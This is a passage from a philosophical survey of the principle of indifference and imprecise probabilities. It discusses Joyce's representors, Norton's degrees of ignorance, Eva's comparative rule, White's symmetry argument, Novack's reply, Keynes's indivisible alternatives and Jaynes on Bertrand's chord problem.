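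Knowledge of that kind does affect the members of a vacuous set. Suppose a ball could have any of ten colours, and you learn that it is black or white. A member that gave each colour 0.1 then gives black 0.5. A member that gave black 0.6, white 0.1 and the other colours 0.3 between them then gives black 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. No member lowers its value for black, and every member that had some credence in both black and the excluded colours raises it. So the vacuous set respects a version of Wilcox's judgment in which you compare your opinion of one ball before and after learning this, but it does not rank the two urns. Anyone who feels sure that the urn with two colours is the better bet has a reason to doubt that both of Walley's principles hold. Piatti and colleagues, who accept the principles as marks of ignorance, suggest that we may have to give them up in real statistical problems.

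### Which functions belong in the set?

Most people know at least something about most things, so a defender of representors has to explain how evidence narrows them. As Vallinder formulates Joyce's view, your representor should contain all and only the functions compatible with your evidence. The hard part is explaining what makes a function compatible with the evidence.

White offered a strict reading, the Chance Grounding Thesis, on which you may have a sharp credence only if you know the relevant chances, and otherwise your spread should cover every chance that your evidence leaves open. White then objected that a random wave of the hand would seem to sharpen your opinion. Suppose one of two urns holds a gold marble and you have no idea which. The thesis gives "the gold marble is in the left urn" a spread from 0 to 1. If you wave your hand over the urns and let it drop on one at random,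 the chance that it drops on the urn with the marble is 1/2. You should then have a credence of exactly 1/2 that the marble is in the urn under your hand, even though waving your hand has taught you nothing about the urns.

Suppose a member of the representor assigns probability q to the marble being in the left urn. Your hand is equally likely to drop on either urn, so this member assigns "the marble is under my hand" a probability of q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 1/2 whatever q is. It still assigns q to the left urn, so your opinion about that urn is no more precise than before. The gesture has introduced a new proposition with a known chance, much as tossing a fair coin to choose an urn guarantees you an even chance of choosing correctly.

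That answers the charge of sharpening, but the result is odd. Once you see that your hand is on the left urn, "the marble is under my hand" and "the marble is in the left urn" must be both true or both false, so your credence in the first goes from 1/2 to a spread from 0 to 1. This is a case of dilation, which many philosophers regard as a serious objection to spreads.

Joyce rejected the Chance Grounding Thesis because of a different example. An urn holds coins of various biases, and for every coin with a chance x of landing heads there is another with a chance of 1 − x. Someone draws a coin at random to toss. For all you know, its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, so under the thesis your credence in heads should be spread as widely as possible. But each pair of coins has an average chance of (x + 1 − x)/2 = 1/2, so the average for the whole urn is also 1/2, however many pairs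 it holds and whatever their biases. Joyce concludes that every probability function in your set should give heads 1/2, which makes your credence sharp.

Vallinder reports a suggestion that the timing matters. Before the draw, the next coin tossed has a known chance of 1/2 of landing heads, so the thesis allows a sharp credence. After the draw, the coin has one particular bias, and perhaps your credence should then spread from 0 to 1. This seems wrong, because you do not give up your credence of 1/2 when you draw a marble from the known urn and hold it unseen in your fist.

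The paired coins give you what Walley called evidence of symmetry. You know that the coins come in pairs and that the draw was random, and this rules out the lopsided functions.

Vallinder therefore revises the thesis so that each member should correspond to a density over the possible chances, and the representor should include every density that meets the constraints your evidence imposes. For the paired coins, only densities symmetric around 1/2 qualify, and all of them give heads 1/2. But much of our evidence is not about chances. Vallinder and a friend who loves spicy food have eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, together a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.001 that the friend will eat it tonight is clearly too low and 0.9 is clearly too high, but it is hard to say which facts about chances rule them out.

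A more general disagreement is over whether to admit every function that your evidence does not exclude, or only those that some consideration positively supports. The paired coins do not decide between these standards, since the random draw excludes lopsided functions on either. But suppose an urn holds two coins, with chances of heads of 0.1 and 0.9, and someone has chosen one of them by a method you know nothing about. Functions that are certain of either coin are consistent with all you know, so the permissive standard gives heads a spread from 0.1 to 0.9. If a function needs support, there must be some reason to lean towards one coin. Perhaps the person likes heads, but perhaps the person likes tails. If these reasons cancel out, only 1/2 is left, as the principle of indifference recommends. If each reason admits its own function, both lopsided functions are admitted and the spread remains.

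A third standard falls between these two. You first ask, as someone with sharp credences would, which functions fit the evidence, favor simple hypotheses and take account of what reliable people think. If several functions do equally well and choosing one would be arbitrary, you include them all. This standard gives a sharp 1/2 for the paired coins, where choosing 1/2 is not arbitrary, and it can give a moderate spread for the friend's dinner.

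Critics reply that this replaces one arbitrary number with two. They ask why a spread should run from 0.3 to 0.7 rather than from 0.31 to 0.72. A defender can say that the exact ends are part of the mathematical model and stand in for a vague boundary, like that of a heap. That is a fair answer, but people with sharp credences can also say that 0.75 stands in for a vague opinion somewhere around 0.75. They can't use this answer to replace a spread from 0.1 to 0.9 with a credence of 1/2, because nobody would describe that spread as an opinion somewhere around 1/2.

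Vallinder thinks Joyce's version of the view faces a dilemma. The rule that credences should follow known chances fixes your credence in heads given that the chance of heads is 0.3, but not your credence that the chance is 0.3. If your set includes every credence function that obeys such rules, then before you have any evidence, every proposition that could be either true or false has a spread from 0 to 1. You can narrow the spreads with further rules, but those rules go beyond the evidence much as the principle of indifference does. Vallinder concludes that the choice of a starting set must be largely subjective, and that sets then lose much of their advantage over sharp credences chosen subjectively.

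A probability function can assign such a high probability to a coin's being biased towards heads that 1,000 evenly split tosses barely lower it. A permissive defender of sharp credences has to say that you may adopt this function, but Joyce has to say that you must include it in your set if it is compatible with your evidence.

All these standards apply to functions one at a time. Moss points out that your rationality might instead depend on features of the representor as a whole. Joyce's Symmetry is already a rule about the whole representor, since it allows a lopsided function only if its mirror images are included too. Moss uses rules of this kind to defend representors against the charge that they prevent learning.

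## Two further views: no comparison, and free choice

Joyce keeps the rules of probability but gives up the single probability function. Norton and Eva give up more, since Norton thinks that no kind of probability represents total ignorance, and Eva thinks that an ignorant person should not compare the cells of a partition at all. Subjectivists keep the single function but deny that you must treat two propositions alike when your evidence about them is symmetric.

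### A single degree of ignorance

Treating the two liquids alike in the wine-and-water problem left many distributions open, but with more ignorance, no distribution is possible. Suppose you know only that a quantity x lies between 0 and 1. If you rewrite the problem in terms of 1 − x, the description has exactly the same form, so your distribution should be the same for 1 − x as for x. Half your credence must then lie below 1/2. But you could also rewrite the problem in terms of 1 − √(2x − x²). This quantity also runs from 0 to 1, and applying the formula to it gives x again, so Norton thinks that your distribution should be the same for it too. The formula turns every value below about 0.293 into one above it, and the reverse, so half your credence must lie below 0.293. That leaves no credence for the values from 0.293 to 1/2. Norton extends the argument to show that every other interval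 gets no credence either.

Norton therefore keeps equal treatment and replaces probability with a model in which degrees of belief need not be numbers. They only need an order, in which a proposition never ranks below anything that entails it. A totally ignorant person has three degrees of belief: certainty for necessary truths, complete disbelief for contradictions, and a single degree of ignorance, I, for everything else.

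Keynes's three countries illustrate Norton's reasoning. Treating all three alike gives France the same degree as Great Britain, and treating France and the British Isles alike gives those two the same degree. The British Isles therefore get the same degree as Great Britain alone. This would be a contradiction if the degrees were probabilities above 0, because probabilities add, but Norton's degrees do not.

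Norton gives a second derivation, in case someone objects that a list of two and a list of three differ in a way that matters. It uses a secret code. A message about the propositions "land" and "sea" can take sixteen logically distinct forms, each with a code number. There are two code books, and the second swaps every message with its negation, so code 6 means "sea" in one book and "not sea" in the other. If you know nothing about land or sea, switching books should not change your degree of belief in the content of code 6, so "sea" and "not sea" get the same degree. The same goes for every other message and its negation, apart from the necessary truth and the contradiction.

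"Sea but not land" entails "sea", so its degree is no higher than that of "sea". "Sea" has the same degree as "not sea", which entails "land or not sea", so the degree of "not sea" is no higher than that of "land or not sea". But "land or not sea" is the negation of "sea but not land" and has the same degree as it. All four degrees must therefore be equal.

*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) lists three conditions that Norton later set for representing ignorance. Degrees must not add like probabilities, and they must stay the same both when the possibilities are redescribed and when every proposition swaps values with its negation. Norton thinks that even the set of all probability functions fails the last condition. For example, if a function gives each of three doors 1/3, the swap gives each door 2/3 but gives "door 1 or door 2" only 1/3, so the result is not a probability function. A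 defender of the set can reply that the spreads pass the test, since every proposition that could be true or false still has a spread from 0 to 1.

### The million-dollar bet

Eva uses comparisons of confidence instead of degrees. In these terms, Norton's view is that you should be equally confident in all the cells of any partition you have no evidence about. In the cube factory, you would then be as confident that the area of a face is between 1 and 2 square feet as that it is between 1 and 4.

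Eva tests this with a choice. You can take a free ticket that pays $1,000,000 if the area is between 1 and 2, or buy, at any price above zero, a ticket that pays the same if the area is between 1 and 4. Eva assumes that if you are equally confident in two propositions, you won't pay anything to exchange a bet on one for a bet on the other with the same prizes. So if you follow Norton, you will take the free ticket, even if the other costs only a cent. Eva thinks this is plainly irrational, because you have no evidence against an area between 2 and 4, yet you refuse to pay a cent to win a million dollars if the area falls there.

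Norton had counted the equal ranking as a point in the theory's favour, so the dispute is about what a degree of ignorance is supposed to do. Paying a cent for the wider ticket is betting a cent that the area is between 2 and 4. Norton's ignorant person doesn't rule out an area in that range, and might well take the bet. But then the value of a ticket depends on more than your degree of belief that it will pay, so Norton's degrees are little guide to how to act.

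In *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, Novack reads the principle in a way that makes the equal ranking harmless. On this reading, the principle requires only that your beliefs not lean towards either proposition, and you can meet that requirement by suspending judgement about both. You can suspend judgement on whether Bertrand Russell wore a blue sweater on his fortieth birthday, and also on whether he wore one on his fortieth or forty-first. Novack sees nothing wrong with that, although the second proposition is true whenever the first is. White disagrees and thinks the weaker proposition must have more support. If Norton's degree I means suspended judgement, Eva's assumption about bets no longer applies. But suspended judgement also doesn't explain why the wider ticket is worth a cent.

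### Making no comparison

Eva's own rule is that if you have no evidence about a partition, you should make no comparison between its cells.

Eva illustrates the rule with four probability functions for the cube factory:

| Member | Area 0–1 (side at most 1 foot) | Area 1–2 | Area 2–3 | Area 3–4 | Area 1–4 (side over 1 foot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
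| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

For each band of area, one member gives that band a higher value than any other band, so no two bands are comparable. The two cells for length are also incomparable, because member A gives "the side is at most 1 foot" 0.7 and its negation 0.3, while the other three members give them 0.1 and 0.9. But every member gives "area 1 to 4" a higher value than "area 1 to 2", so you can prefer the ticket on the wider range.

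"The side is at most 1 foot" has the spread {0.1, 0.7}, and its negation has the spread {0.3, 0.9}. Because these spreads differ, Eva's rule is weaker than the requirement that cells have the same spread. Three of the four members favour the longer side, but the rule ignores how many members favour each proposition, so one that favours the shorter side is enough to prevent a comparison. That member has to give its favoured band more than 1/2. If each member gave one band 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, every member would give the longer side at least 0.6, and you would be more confident in it.

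Eva thinks that your opinion consists of the comparisons, not this set of functions, and many sets produce the same comparisons. For these four bands, the vacuous set also produces them, although its spreads all run from 0 to 1.

The rule leaves you with very few comparisons. Eva assumes that:

- your rankings are transitive, and you are more confident in a certain truth than in a contradiction;
- if p entails q, you are at least as confident in q as in p;
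- if you are at least as confident in q as in p, you are at least as confident in not-p as in not-q.

Suppose you have no evidence about any partition whose cells could each be true or false. Eva proves that you are then at least as confident in q as in p exactly when p entails q.

One half of this is the second assumption. For the other half, suppose that p could be false, and that you are at least as confident in q as in p although p does not entail q. The propositions "p but not q" and "not p" cannot both be true, so they can be cells of one partition, and Eva's rule forbids you to compare them. By the third assumption, you are at least as confident in "not p" as in "not q". You are also at least as confident in "not q" as in "p but not q", because "p but not q" entails "not q". By transitivity, you are at least as confident in "not p" as in "p but not q", which is the comparison Eva's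 rule forbids.

The argument is shorter if p is certain. You would then be at least as confident in q as in a certain truth, and so at least as confident in q as in "not q". The rule forbids this if q could be true or false, and the first assumption forbids it if q is a contradiction.

So with no evidence, your ranking only reflects which propositions entail which. This gives the answer Eva wants for the million-dollar bet, because "area 1 to 2" entails "area 1 to 4". But many people would pay a cent to exchange a ticket on "area 1 to 2" for a ticket on the rest of the range, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 4. Neither proposition entails the other, so on Eva's rule you have no view about which is more likely.

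### Learning from comparisons

If you conditionalise on e, you get your new credences in p and q by dividing your old credences in "e and p" and "e and q" by your old credence in e. So your new credence in q is higher than your new credence in p exactly when your old credence in "e and q" was higher than your old credence in "e and p". Eva turns this into a rule for people without numerical credences. After learning e, they should rank q and p as they previously ranked "e and q" and "e and p". If those two were incomparable, q and p are now incomparable.

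In Eva's example, you know that Sue comes from France, Great Britain or Ireland, and have no evidence about which. You also know that rugby is more popular in Ireland than in the other two. Eva's three functions for this case narrowly break the rule, since none gives France more than 1/2, and so none puts France ahead of the British Isles. Moving 0.05 within each function repairs this:

| Member | France, Great Britain, Ireland | "…and likes rugby" | After learning that Sue likes rugby |
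|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| B | 0.20, 0.55, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 |
| C | 0.20, 0.25, 0.55 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.69 |

At first, the three countries are incomparable. But every member gives "Sue is Irish and likes rugby" a higher value than the matching propositions for France and Great Britain. Once you learn that Sue likes rugby, you are more confident in Ireland than in either of the others, and equally confident in those two.

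The new ranking was therefore already present in your ranking of the conjunctions. If you started with only the comparisons that follow from entailment, Eva's rule would never take you beyond entailment. After learning e, you would rank q at least as high as p only if "e and p" entailed q. Any further ranking has to come from comparisons you made before learning e.

Eva discusses this worry using an urn that holds either only green marbles or marbles of several colours, one tenth of them green. You have no evidence about which urn it is, and you draw a green marble. Eva's rule makes you more confident in the all-green urn if you already ranked "all-green urn, green draw" above "mixed urn, green draw". Eva thinks you should rank them this way, since nothing favours either urn and a green draw is much more likely from the all-green one. Defenders of representors can object that you learn in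 Eva's model only because it starts with this extra comparison. Eva replies that the comparison would not help them. Even if every credence function in a representor ranked the two this way, the credences in the all-green urn would still cover everything between 0 and 1, as happens with vacuous sets.

The arithmetic does not bear this out. Let p be the probability that a member gives to the all-green urn. That member makes the comparison only if p is greater than (1 − p)/10, and so greater than 1/11. The spread therefore starts at 1/11. After a green draw, the member's probability for the all-green urn is

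p / (p + (1 − p)/10),

which is 1/2 when p is 1/11 and rises with p. The spread moves from between 1/11 and 1 to between 1/2 and 1, and every member now favours the all-green urn. A representor with the extra comparison learns just what Eva's model learns.

Eva's reason for the comparison also leads back to the principle of indifference. Suppose a lamp is certain to light if the urn is all green and has a 99% chance of lighting if it is mixed. Nothing favours either urn, and the light is more likely with the all-green one, so by the same reasoning p must be greater than 0.99(1 − p), which puts p above about 0.497. A lamp with the chances reversed would keep p below about 0.503. If you accept this reasoning for every such lamp, however small the difference between its chances, every member must give each urn exactly 1/2, as the principle of indifference does. Eva needs a reason to accept the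 comparison for the marbles and reject it for the lamps.

In *Ignorance and the Expressiveness of Single- and Set-Valued Probability Models of Belief*, Snow (2013) makes the extra structure explicit. Snow also assumes that without evidence you rank one proposition at least as high as another only if the second entails the first. To let evidence overcome this ignorance, Snow uses a separate set of functions for each basic possibility, in which that possibility has at least some small fixed probability. Ignorance does not determine this minimum, so someone has to choose it. You rank one proposition above another if all the functions in at least one set do. With a minimum of 0.1, you will rank one possibility above another once your evidence is nine times as probable given the first as given the second. A single set with a minimum for every possibility works badly on long lists: with 100 possibilities,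 evidence would have to favour one of them by a factor of at least 99 before you ranked it above its negation.

The updating rule has less support than conditionalisation. Eva reports arguments for it from accuracy and from changing one's mind as little as possible, but they assume that you can compare every pair of propositions, which Eva denies in the treatment of ignorance. Eva (2023) later evaluated the rule in full in *Comparative Learning*. Eva and Stern show that even people who only make comparisons, without using numbers, can lose opinions when they get new evidence.

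### What symmetry can settle

Subjectivists respond to the paradoxes by placing fewer constraints on credences. They require your credences to obey the rules of probability and require you to update them by conditionalisation, but they allow two people with the same evidence to start with different credences. If your evidence favours neither of two propositions, you may give them equal credence, but you don't have to.

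Part of the case for this view is that symmetry can transfer probabilities from one proposition to another but cannot supply them in the first place. Van Fraassen's *Indifference* opens with a puzzle that illustrates the transfer. Two islands lie in a river, one upstream of the other. A bridge joins each island to each bank, and a fifth bridge joins the islands. After a storm, each bridge has an independent 50% chance of having washed away. A traveller wants to cross the river, and a boatman wants to sail downstream past the bridges. The traveller needs a route over standing bridges, and the boatman needs a route through missing ones. The two face mazes of the same shape, so they have the same chance of success. Exactly one of them will succeed, because the boat can get through exactly when no unbroken path crosses the river. The traveller's chance is therefore 1/2.

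You can see this without going through the 32 combinations of bridges. But the argument requires each bridge to have a 50% chance of washing away, independently of the others. If the chance were 30%, the traveller and the boatman would no longer have equivalent problems. If you knew only that storms sometimes destroy bridges, you would have no probabilities to start from.

Van Fraassen then examines the most successful attempt to get the starting probabilities from symmetry too. For a quantity that cannot be negative, such as a length, the choice of units should not matter. Only a distribution that gives equal credence to equal ratios meets this condition, so 1 to 10 gets as much credence as 10 to 100. This distribution resolves the cube factory problem if we exclude sizes near zero. Suppose the side is between 1 and 3 centimetres, so the area of a face is between 1 and 9 square centimetres.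 The probability that the side is at most 2 is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The probability that the area is at most 4 is log 4 / log 9, which is the same number.

The philosopher Peter Milne tried this method on a 10-cubic-centimetre mixture of wine and water, with at least 1 cubic centimetre of each. The method gives a probability of about 0.27 that at least half the mixture is water when applied to water's share of the total, but 1/2 when applied to the ratio of wine to water. It gives consistent answers when a quantity is squared or inverted, but not when a ratio is converted to a share, which also involves addition. Van Fraassen concludes that symmetry can give a unique answer once you have chosen a model of the problem, but that choosing the model carries a risk you can avoid only if you stop theorising.

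A defender of equal credence can accept all this and still hold that symmetry fixes your credences in easier cases, such as the three doors. Meacham's *Impermissive Bayesianism* denies even that. We could measure where the prize is by the inverse of 1 plus its distance from a point to the left of the doors. If the doors occupy the stretches from 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 metres away, a flat distribution over that quantity gives them credences of 5/9, 5/18 and 1/6. Nobody would naturally use this scale, but Meacham's point is that we still need an argument that natural scales are a guide to what we should believe.

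Meacham presents the problem as a choice between three bad options. If you must be indifferent over every way of dividing the possibilities, the principle is inconsistent. If you may choose any division, the principle is trivial, since you can find one to suit almost any credences. If you must use one particular division, the choice of that division looks arbitrary.

White hoped to avoid this by making equal credence depend on having no more reason to believe one proposition than another, instead of on a division. White also argued that the claims of symmetry about length and area cannot both be true. Meacham replies that this defence depends on what "no more reason" means, and tries three definitions:

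- You have no more reason for one proposition than for another if the highest credence that anyone could rationally give them is the same. That highest credence is 1 for both "area 1 to 2" and "area 1 to 4", since you could learn that either is true. The principle then contradicts itself.
- You have no more reason for one than for the other if you ought to give them the same credence. The principle then says only that you ought to give the same credence to propositions to which you ought to give the same credence.
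- You have no more reason for one than for the other if some chosen probability function gives them the same value on your evidence. You would then have to justify choosing that function.

Meacham offers these as toy definitions, and White could reject all three and treat reasons as basic. Most people understand that footprints leading to door 2 are a reason to look there, without having a definition of "reason". But in the cube factory case, which is the one that matters here, our ordinary understanding of reasons leads us to contradictory answers.

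### Is an unequal credence arbitrary?

White's objection to a credence of 0.327, that nothing justifies leaning one way, also applies to the permissive view. White also argues against that view with the example of a trial. Suppose the same evidence would make it rational to believe that Smith is guilty and also rational to believe that Smith is innocent. Then it is hard to see why you should weigh the evidence instead of flipping a coin or taking a pill that gives you one of the beliefs.

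Meacham answers that the permission is narrower than this suggests. People who conditionalise can choose only their starting credences. Those credences and their evidence then determine all their later credences, so flipping a coin to change a credence breaks the rule. You might also object to someone forming a belief by, for instance, taking a pill, whether or not you think the evidence allows only one answer.

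Meacham also denies that evidence supports a conclusion by itself. Suppose a red light comes on. You should become more confident that a machine is working if you think the light shows that it is, and less confident if you think it shows a fault. Jurors who start with different background opinions can likewise disagree about whether Smith is guilty. Each juror should act on the opinion he or she actually has, so a juror who is nearly certain of guilt should not vote to acquit just because a more doubtful opinion would also have been rational.

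A juror who starts with the one correct set of credences can still end up far from the truth when the evidence is misleading.

These replies show that a permissive view is coherent, but they give no reason for leaning towards a proposition. A subjectivist's best response is that everyone with sharp credences has to lean somewhere. If you give each of Keynes's three countries 1/3, you favour the British Isles over France. If you give France and the British Isles 1/2 each, you favour France over at least one of Ireland and Great Britain, and probably both. A ban on leaning without a reason would therefore rule out every probability function, unless your evidence is not symmetric across one of these two lists. White accepts that it cannot be symmetric across both.

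That response is much weaker for the three doors, where the rival scales look contrived. Suppose someone with no information about the prize has a credence of 0.98 that it is behind door 1. A subjectivist who accepts every coherent starting point has to call this rational. Meacham rejects that extreme view because it would also let people ignore known chances, or conclude from a long run of green emeralds that unexamined emeralds are blue. But the requirement to follow known chances does not exclude 0.98 here, because the person doesn't know any chances. A moderate subjectivist who wants to exclude it needs another rule, which will have to be much like the principle of indifference.

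Meacham's example of a newly created mind with no evidence points the other way. If asked for its credence that several thousand chickens are nearby, the mind could hardly be required to answer 0.1 or 0.7, and exactly 1/2 seems no better. Most people would find it odd to call any single answer the only rational one. Joyce would say that the mind should not have a single precise credence, while a subjectivist would say that it may have any of several.

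The two answers are more alike than they seem. Novack argues that, given a few mild assumptions, rejecting the principle of indifference amounts to accepting that your reasons can sometimes permit you to lean either way. If nothing favours A over B and you may still lean towards A, it would be strange if you could not lean towards B instead. A subjectivist who allows credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.3 in tails should therefore also allow 0.3 in heads and 0.7 in tails. The credence functions you may adopt form a symmetric set, like the members of a representor. On Joyce's view, however, one person's opinion includes both functions, while on the subjectivist's view each person picks one and bets accordingly.

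## Are the cells of rival partitions really equally supported?

Joyce, Norton and Eva all assume that your evidence about the cube factory is symmetric both between the two intervals of length and among the four bands of area. White denies that it can be symmetric in both ways. On White's view, the contradiction comes from a mistake about what the evidence supports, not from the principle of indifference.

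### A contradiction without the principle

White's argument mentions no credences at all, only support. Novack sets it out for a factory that makes square plates, and it works the same way for the faces of the cubes:

1. Your evidence is symmetric between "side 0 to 1" and "side 1 to 2", because you know nothing that favours either.
2. For the same reason, it is symmetric between "area 0 to 1" and "area 1 to 2".
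3. "Side 0 to 1" and "area 0 to 1" describe the same cubes, and you know that they do, so your evidence is symmetric between them. The same goes for "side 1 to 2" and "area 1 to 4".
4. Evidential symmetry is transitive. If your evidence is symmetric between p and q, and between q and r, it is symmetric between p and r.
5. So your evidence is symmetric between "area 1 to 2" and "area 0 to 1", hence between "area 1 to 2" and "side 0 to 1", hence between "area 1 to 2" and "side 1 to 2", and finally between "area 1 to 2" and "area 1 to 4".

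White thinks the last line must be false. Every cube with an area from 1 to 2 also has an area from 1 to 4, and you have not ruled out areas from 2 to 4, so the wider range must have more support. If transitivity holds and equivalent propositions have the same support, either the premise about length or the one about area is false.

This result does not depend on the principle of indifference, and even a subjectivist who has never accepted it has to give up one of the lines. So if White is right about transitivity and about the wider range, the trouble in the cube factory cannot be a reason for rejecting the principle in particular.

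The argument does not show which premise is false, and White admits that this is a drawback. You may have more reason to expect one interval than another without being able to tell, and the principle is then no use to you. You should still have equal credence in symmetric propositions, but you won't know which ones are symmetric.

In the wine-and-water problem, though, you can find the mistake. Suppose you know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/2 and 2, and you divide that range at its midpoint, 1.25. Swapping "wine" and "water" leaves your information unchanged, so "the ratio of wine to water is over 1.25" and "the ratio of water to wine is over 1.25" must have equal support. But the ratio of water to wine is over 1.25 exactly when the ratio of wine to water is under 0.8. The lower half of the range, from 0.5 to 1.25, includes all of those mixtures and also the ones from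 0.8 to 1.25. By White's reasoning about wider ranges, the lower half has more support than "under 0.8", and so more than the upper half.

The two halves of the wine scale are not symmetric, and neither are the two halves of the water scale. You know as much about wine as about water, which is a reason to think so, but it is easy to overlook when someone shows you only two equal stretches of one scale. This is good evidence for White's claim that we misjudge symmetry in such cases. It doesn't show where the mistake lies in the cube factory example, because length and area are not interchangeable in the way that wine and water are.

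### Ignorance without reasons

Novack accepts the principle but thinks White's defence gives up too much. Anyone who likes the principle of indifference will probably also like the principle that your evidence is symmetric between two propositions if you are ignorant of everything that bears on which is true. In the factory you are ignorant in this way about length and about area. White has to say that you nevertheless have more reason to believe one proposition than another. Novack replies that a reason you cannot know about has no bearing on what you should believe now. Nobody would call Sherlock Holmes's reasoning faulty for ignoring DNA evidence, since he could not have tested for it.

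So Novack keeps both symmetries and looks for the error in the assumptions about how beliefs should fit together. Novack's version of the principle requires only that you not favor one possibility over another, so applying it to both length and area leads to a contradiction only if favoring neither must obey further rules.

Transitivity is the obvious rule to attack, and Novack uses an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. You glimpsed a getaway car, and the police show you a long row of colour samples. You can't tell neighbouring samples apart, so for each pair of neighbours you have no more reason to think that one matches the car than that the other does. But you can tell the first sample from the thousandth, and you may have much more reason to think the first matches, so the symmetry between neighbours does not carry over to the two ends.

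This refutes transitivity as a universal law, but White needs it only for cases like the factory, where the steps are few and nothing depends on differences too small to notice. Novack recognises that more is needed, and that a single weaker rule, Heredity, would be enough to restore the contradiction. Under Heredity, if two propositions cannot both be true and you lean towards neither, you must favour anything strictly wider than the second over the first. For the cubes, if you lean towards neither "side 0 to 1" nor "area 1 to 2", you must favour "area 1 to 4" over "side 0 to 1". Since "area 1 to 4" is the same as "side 1 to 2", you cannot treat the two intervals of length alike.

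In Novack's main counterexample, a stranger is thinking of two propositions, P and Q, and won't tell you what they are. You learn only that they cannot both be true but could both be false. Novack thinks it is obviously permissible to lean neither way between P and its denial, and neither way between Q and its denial. Yet Q entails "not P" and is narrower than it, so if you also lean towards neither P nor Q, you have broken Heredity.

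Someone who knows only that P and Q exclude each other and might both be false has a reason to favour "not P" over P. They know as much about P as about Q, so the two have equal support. "Not P" is true whenever Q is, and also when both P and Q are false, so it should have more support than Q, and therefore more than P. Novack describes the example as a generalisation of the wine-and-water problem, and the same answer works for both.

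A second example is harder to dismiss. Descartes, in the middle of his meditations, does not lean between "the world is as it seems" and "a demon is deceiving me", nor between "the world is as it seems" and "some trickster or other is deceiving me". A demon is one kind of trickster, so this breaks Heredity too. Novack thinks that Descartes may have gone wrong in how he reached this state, but not simply by being in it. That is plausible if Descartes has suspended judgement, but much less so if he has to set odds. Novack accepts the consequence that degrees of belief need not obey the rules of probability. Someone who wants the principle to supply numerical credences cannot use this defence.

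Novack also linked rejecting the principle to permissivism, the view that the same reasons can permit you to lean either way. If that link holds, a critic who uses the cube factory to refute the principle has to accept that the same person, with the same reasons, could favour either short sides or long ones. Critics who think evidence always settles which way to lean have to find another objection or deny the link.

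Liu's *How to be indifferent* defends the principle with separate replies for permissivists, who think evidence sometimes fails to fix one rational set of credences, and impermissivists, who think it always does fix one. Each reply follows that camp's usual argument for its view. Liu treats rival partitions as an instance of a challenge that both camps already face. In the cube case, a permissivist could presumably accept more than one answer, while an impermissivist would hold that there is a single right answer but, like White, might not be able to say what it is.

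### Equal support or no comparison

"Your evidence supports neither more than the other" can be true in two quite different situations. The evidence may support both equally, or it may not settle how they compare. Equal support is transitive, leaving aside the colour samples, but incomparability is not. Two probability functions are enough to show this for the cubes, if we say that one proposition has more support than another when both functions give it a higher value:

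| Function | Area 0–1 (side 0–1) | Area 1–2 | Area 2–3 | Area 3–4 | Area 1–4 (side 1–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Function A favours "area 0 to 1" over "area 1 to 2", and function B favours the reverse, so the two are incomparable. "Side 0 to 1" and "side 1 to 2" are incomparable for the same reason. Both of White's premises are therefore true, in the sense that neither proposition has more support than the other. But both functions give "area 1 to 4" three times the value of "area 1 to 2", so White's last line is false. The argument fails because this relation isn't transitive, which can be shown here without a series of hundreds of colour samples.

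This preserves the two judgements of symmetry but creates a problem for the principle. If incomparable propositions count as symmetric, the principle requires equal credence in them, and the contradiction returns. A defender can avoid this by restricting the principle to propositions with equal support, but then ignorance alone is not enough for the principle to apply, because ignorance might leave two propositions incomparable. White's wording of the principle is tenable only if evidence never leaves propositions incomparable.

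A small piece of news helps to tell the two situations apart, much as a dollar bonus separates indifference from indecision. Suppose you learn that the factory cannot make sides longer than 1.99 feet. If your evidence had supported the two intervals of length equally, it would now favour the interval of shorter lengths, since only the other has lost any possibilities. Similarly, if you learn that door 2 might have been locked when the prize was hidden, you will think door 1 a better bet than door 2. But the news about 1.99 feet doesn't seem to upset a balance in this way. Most people would say that they still have no idea which interval the side falls in, which suggests that they never judged the two to be equally supported.

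The pair of functions in the table has to be chosen with some care. Someone undecided between only the flat distribution over length and the flat distribution over area would give "side 0 to 1" the values 1/2 and 1/4, and "side 1 to 2" the values 1/2 and 3/4. Neither function favours the shorter interval, so this person leans towards the longer one. Nothing in the story suggests that the factory's cubes are spread evenly over either quantity.

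### Keynes's indivisible alternatives

A defender of equal division could still answer White's question by saying which partition is the symmetric one. Keynes tried this in *A Treatise on Probability*. He restricted the principle to indivisible alternatives, which are those that, as far as you know, you cannot split into further alternatives of the same form.

This deals with the book of unknown colour. "Not red" splits into "black", "blue" and so on, which have the same form as "red", so "red" and "not red" are not a proper pair of alternatives. It also rules out the division into France and the British Isles, since the British Isles split into two countries.

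It is less clear how far the splitting should go. In Novack's version of the example, a murder suspect has fled to northwestern Europe, and the candidates include France, Belgium, England, Scotland and Great Britain. If the alternatives have the form "the suspect is in country x", someone has to decide whether Great Britain is one country or contains several. If they have the form "the suspect is in region x", every alternative can be divided, because France has regions too.

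The cubes raise that problem directly, since every interval of length contains shorter ones. Keynes proposed handling continuous quantities by using a large but finite number of small equal segments as the units. But the segments must be equal in some particular quantity, such as length or area. If we divide the range of lengths into a million equal pieces, half of them lie below 1 foot, but if we divide the range of areas instead, only a quarter correspond to lengths below 1 foot. Using smaller pieces doesn't bring these fractions closer together.

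### Moving, turning and rescaling the circle

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) tried to find the right partition for Bertrand's chord problem. He agreed that our intuitions about which events are equally possible are unreliable, and proposed applying indifference to problems instead. If two people face problems that are the same in every stated respect, they should give the same answer. Bertrand did not state the circle's size, its position or which way the observer faces, so if his question has a definite answer, that answer must not depend on any of these.

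Jaynes imagined people tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. Requiring the probabilities to stay the same when the circle is turned shows only that all directions are equally probable, and Bertrand's three answers already satisfy that condition.

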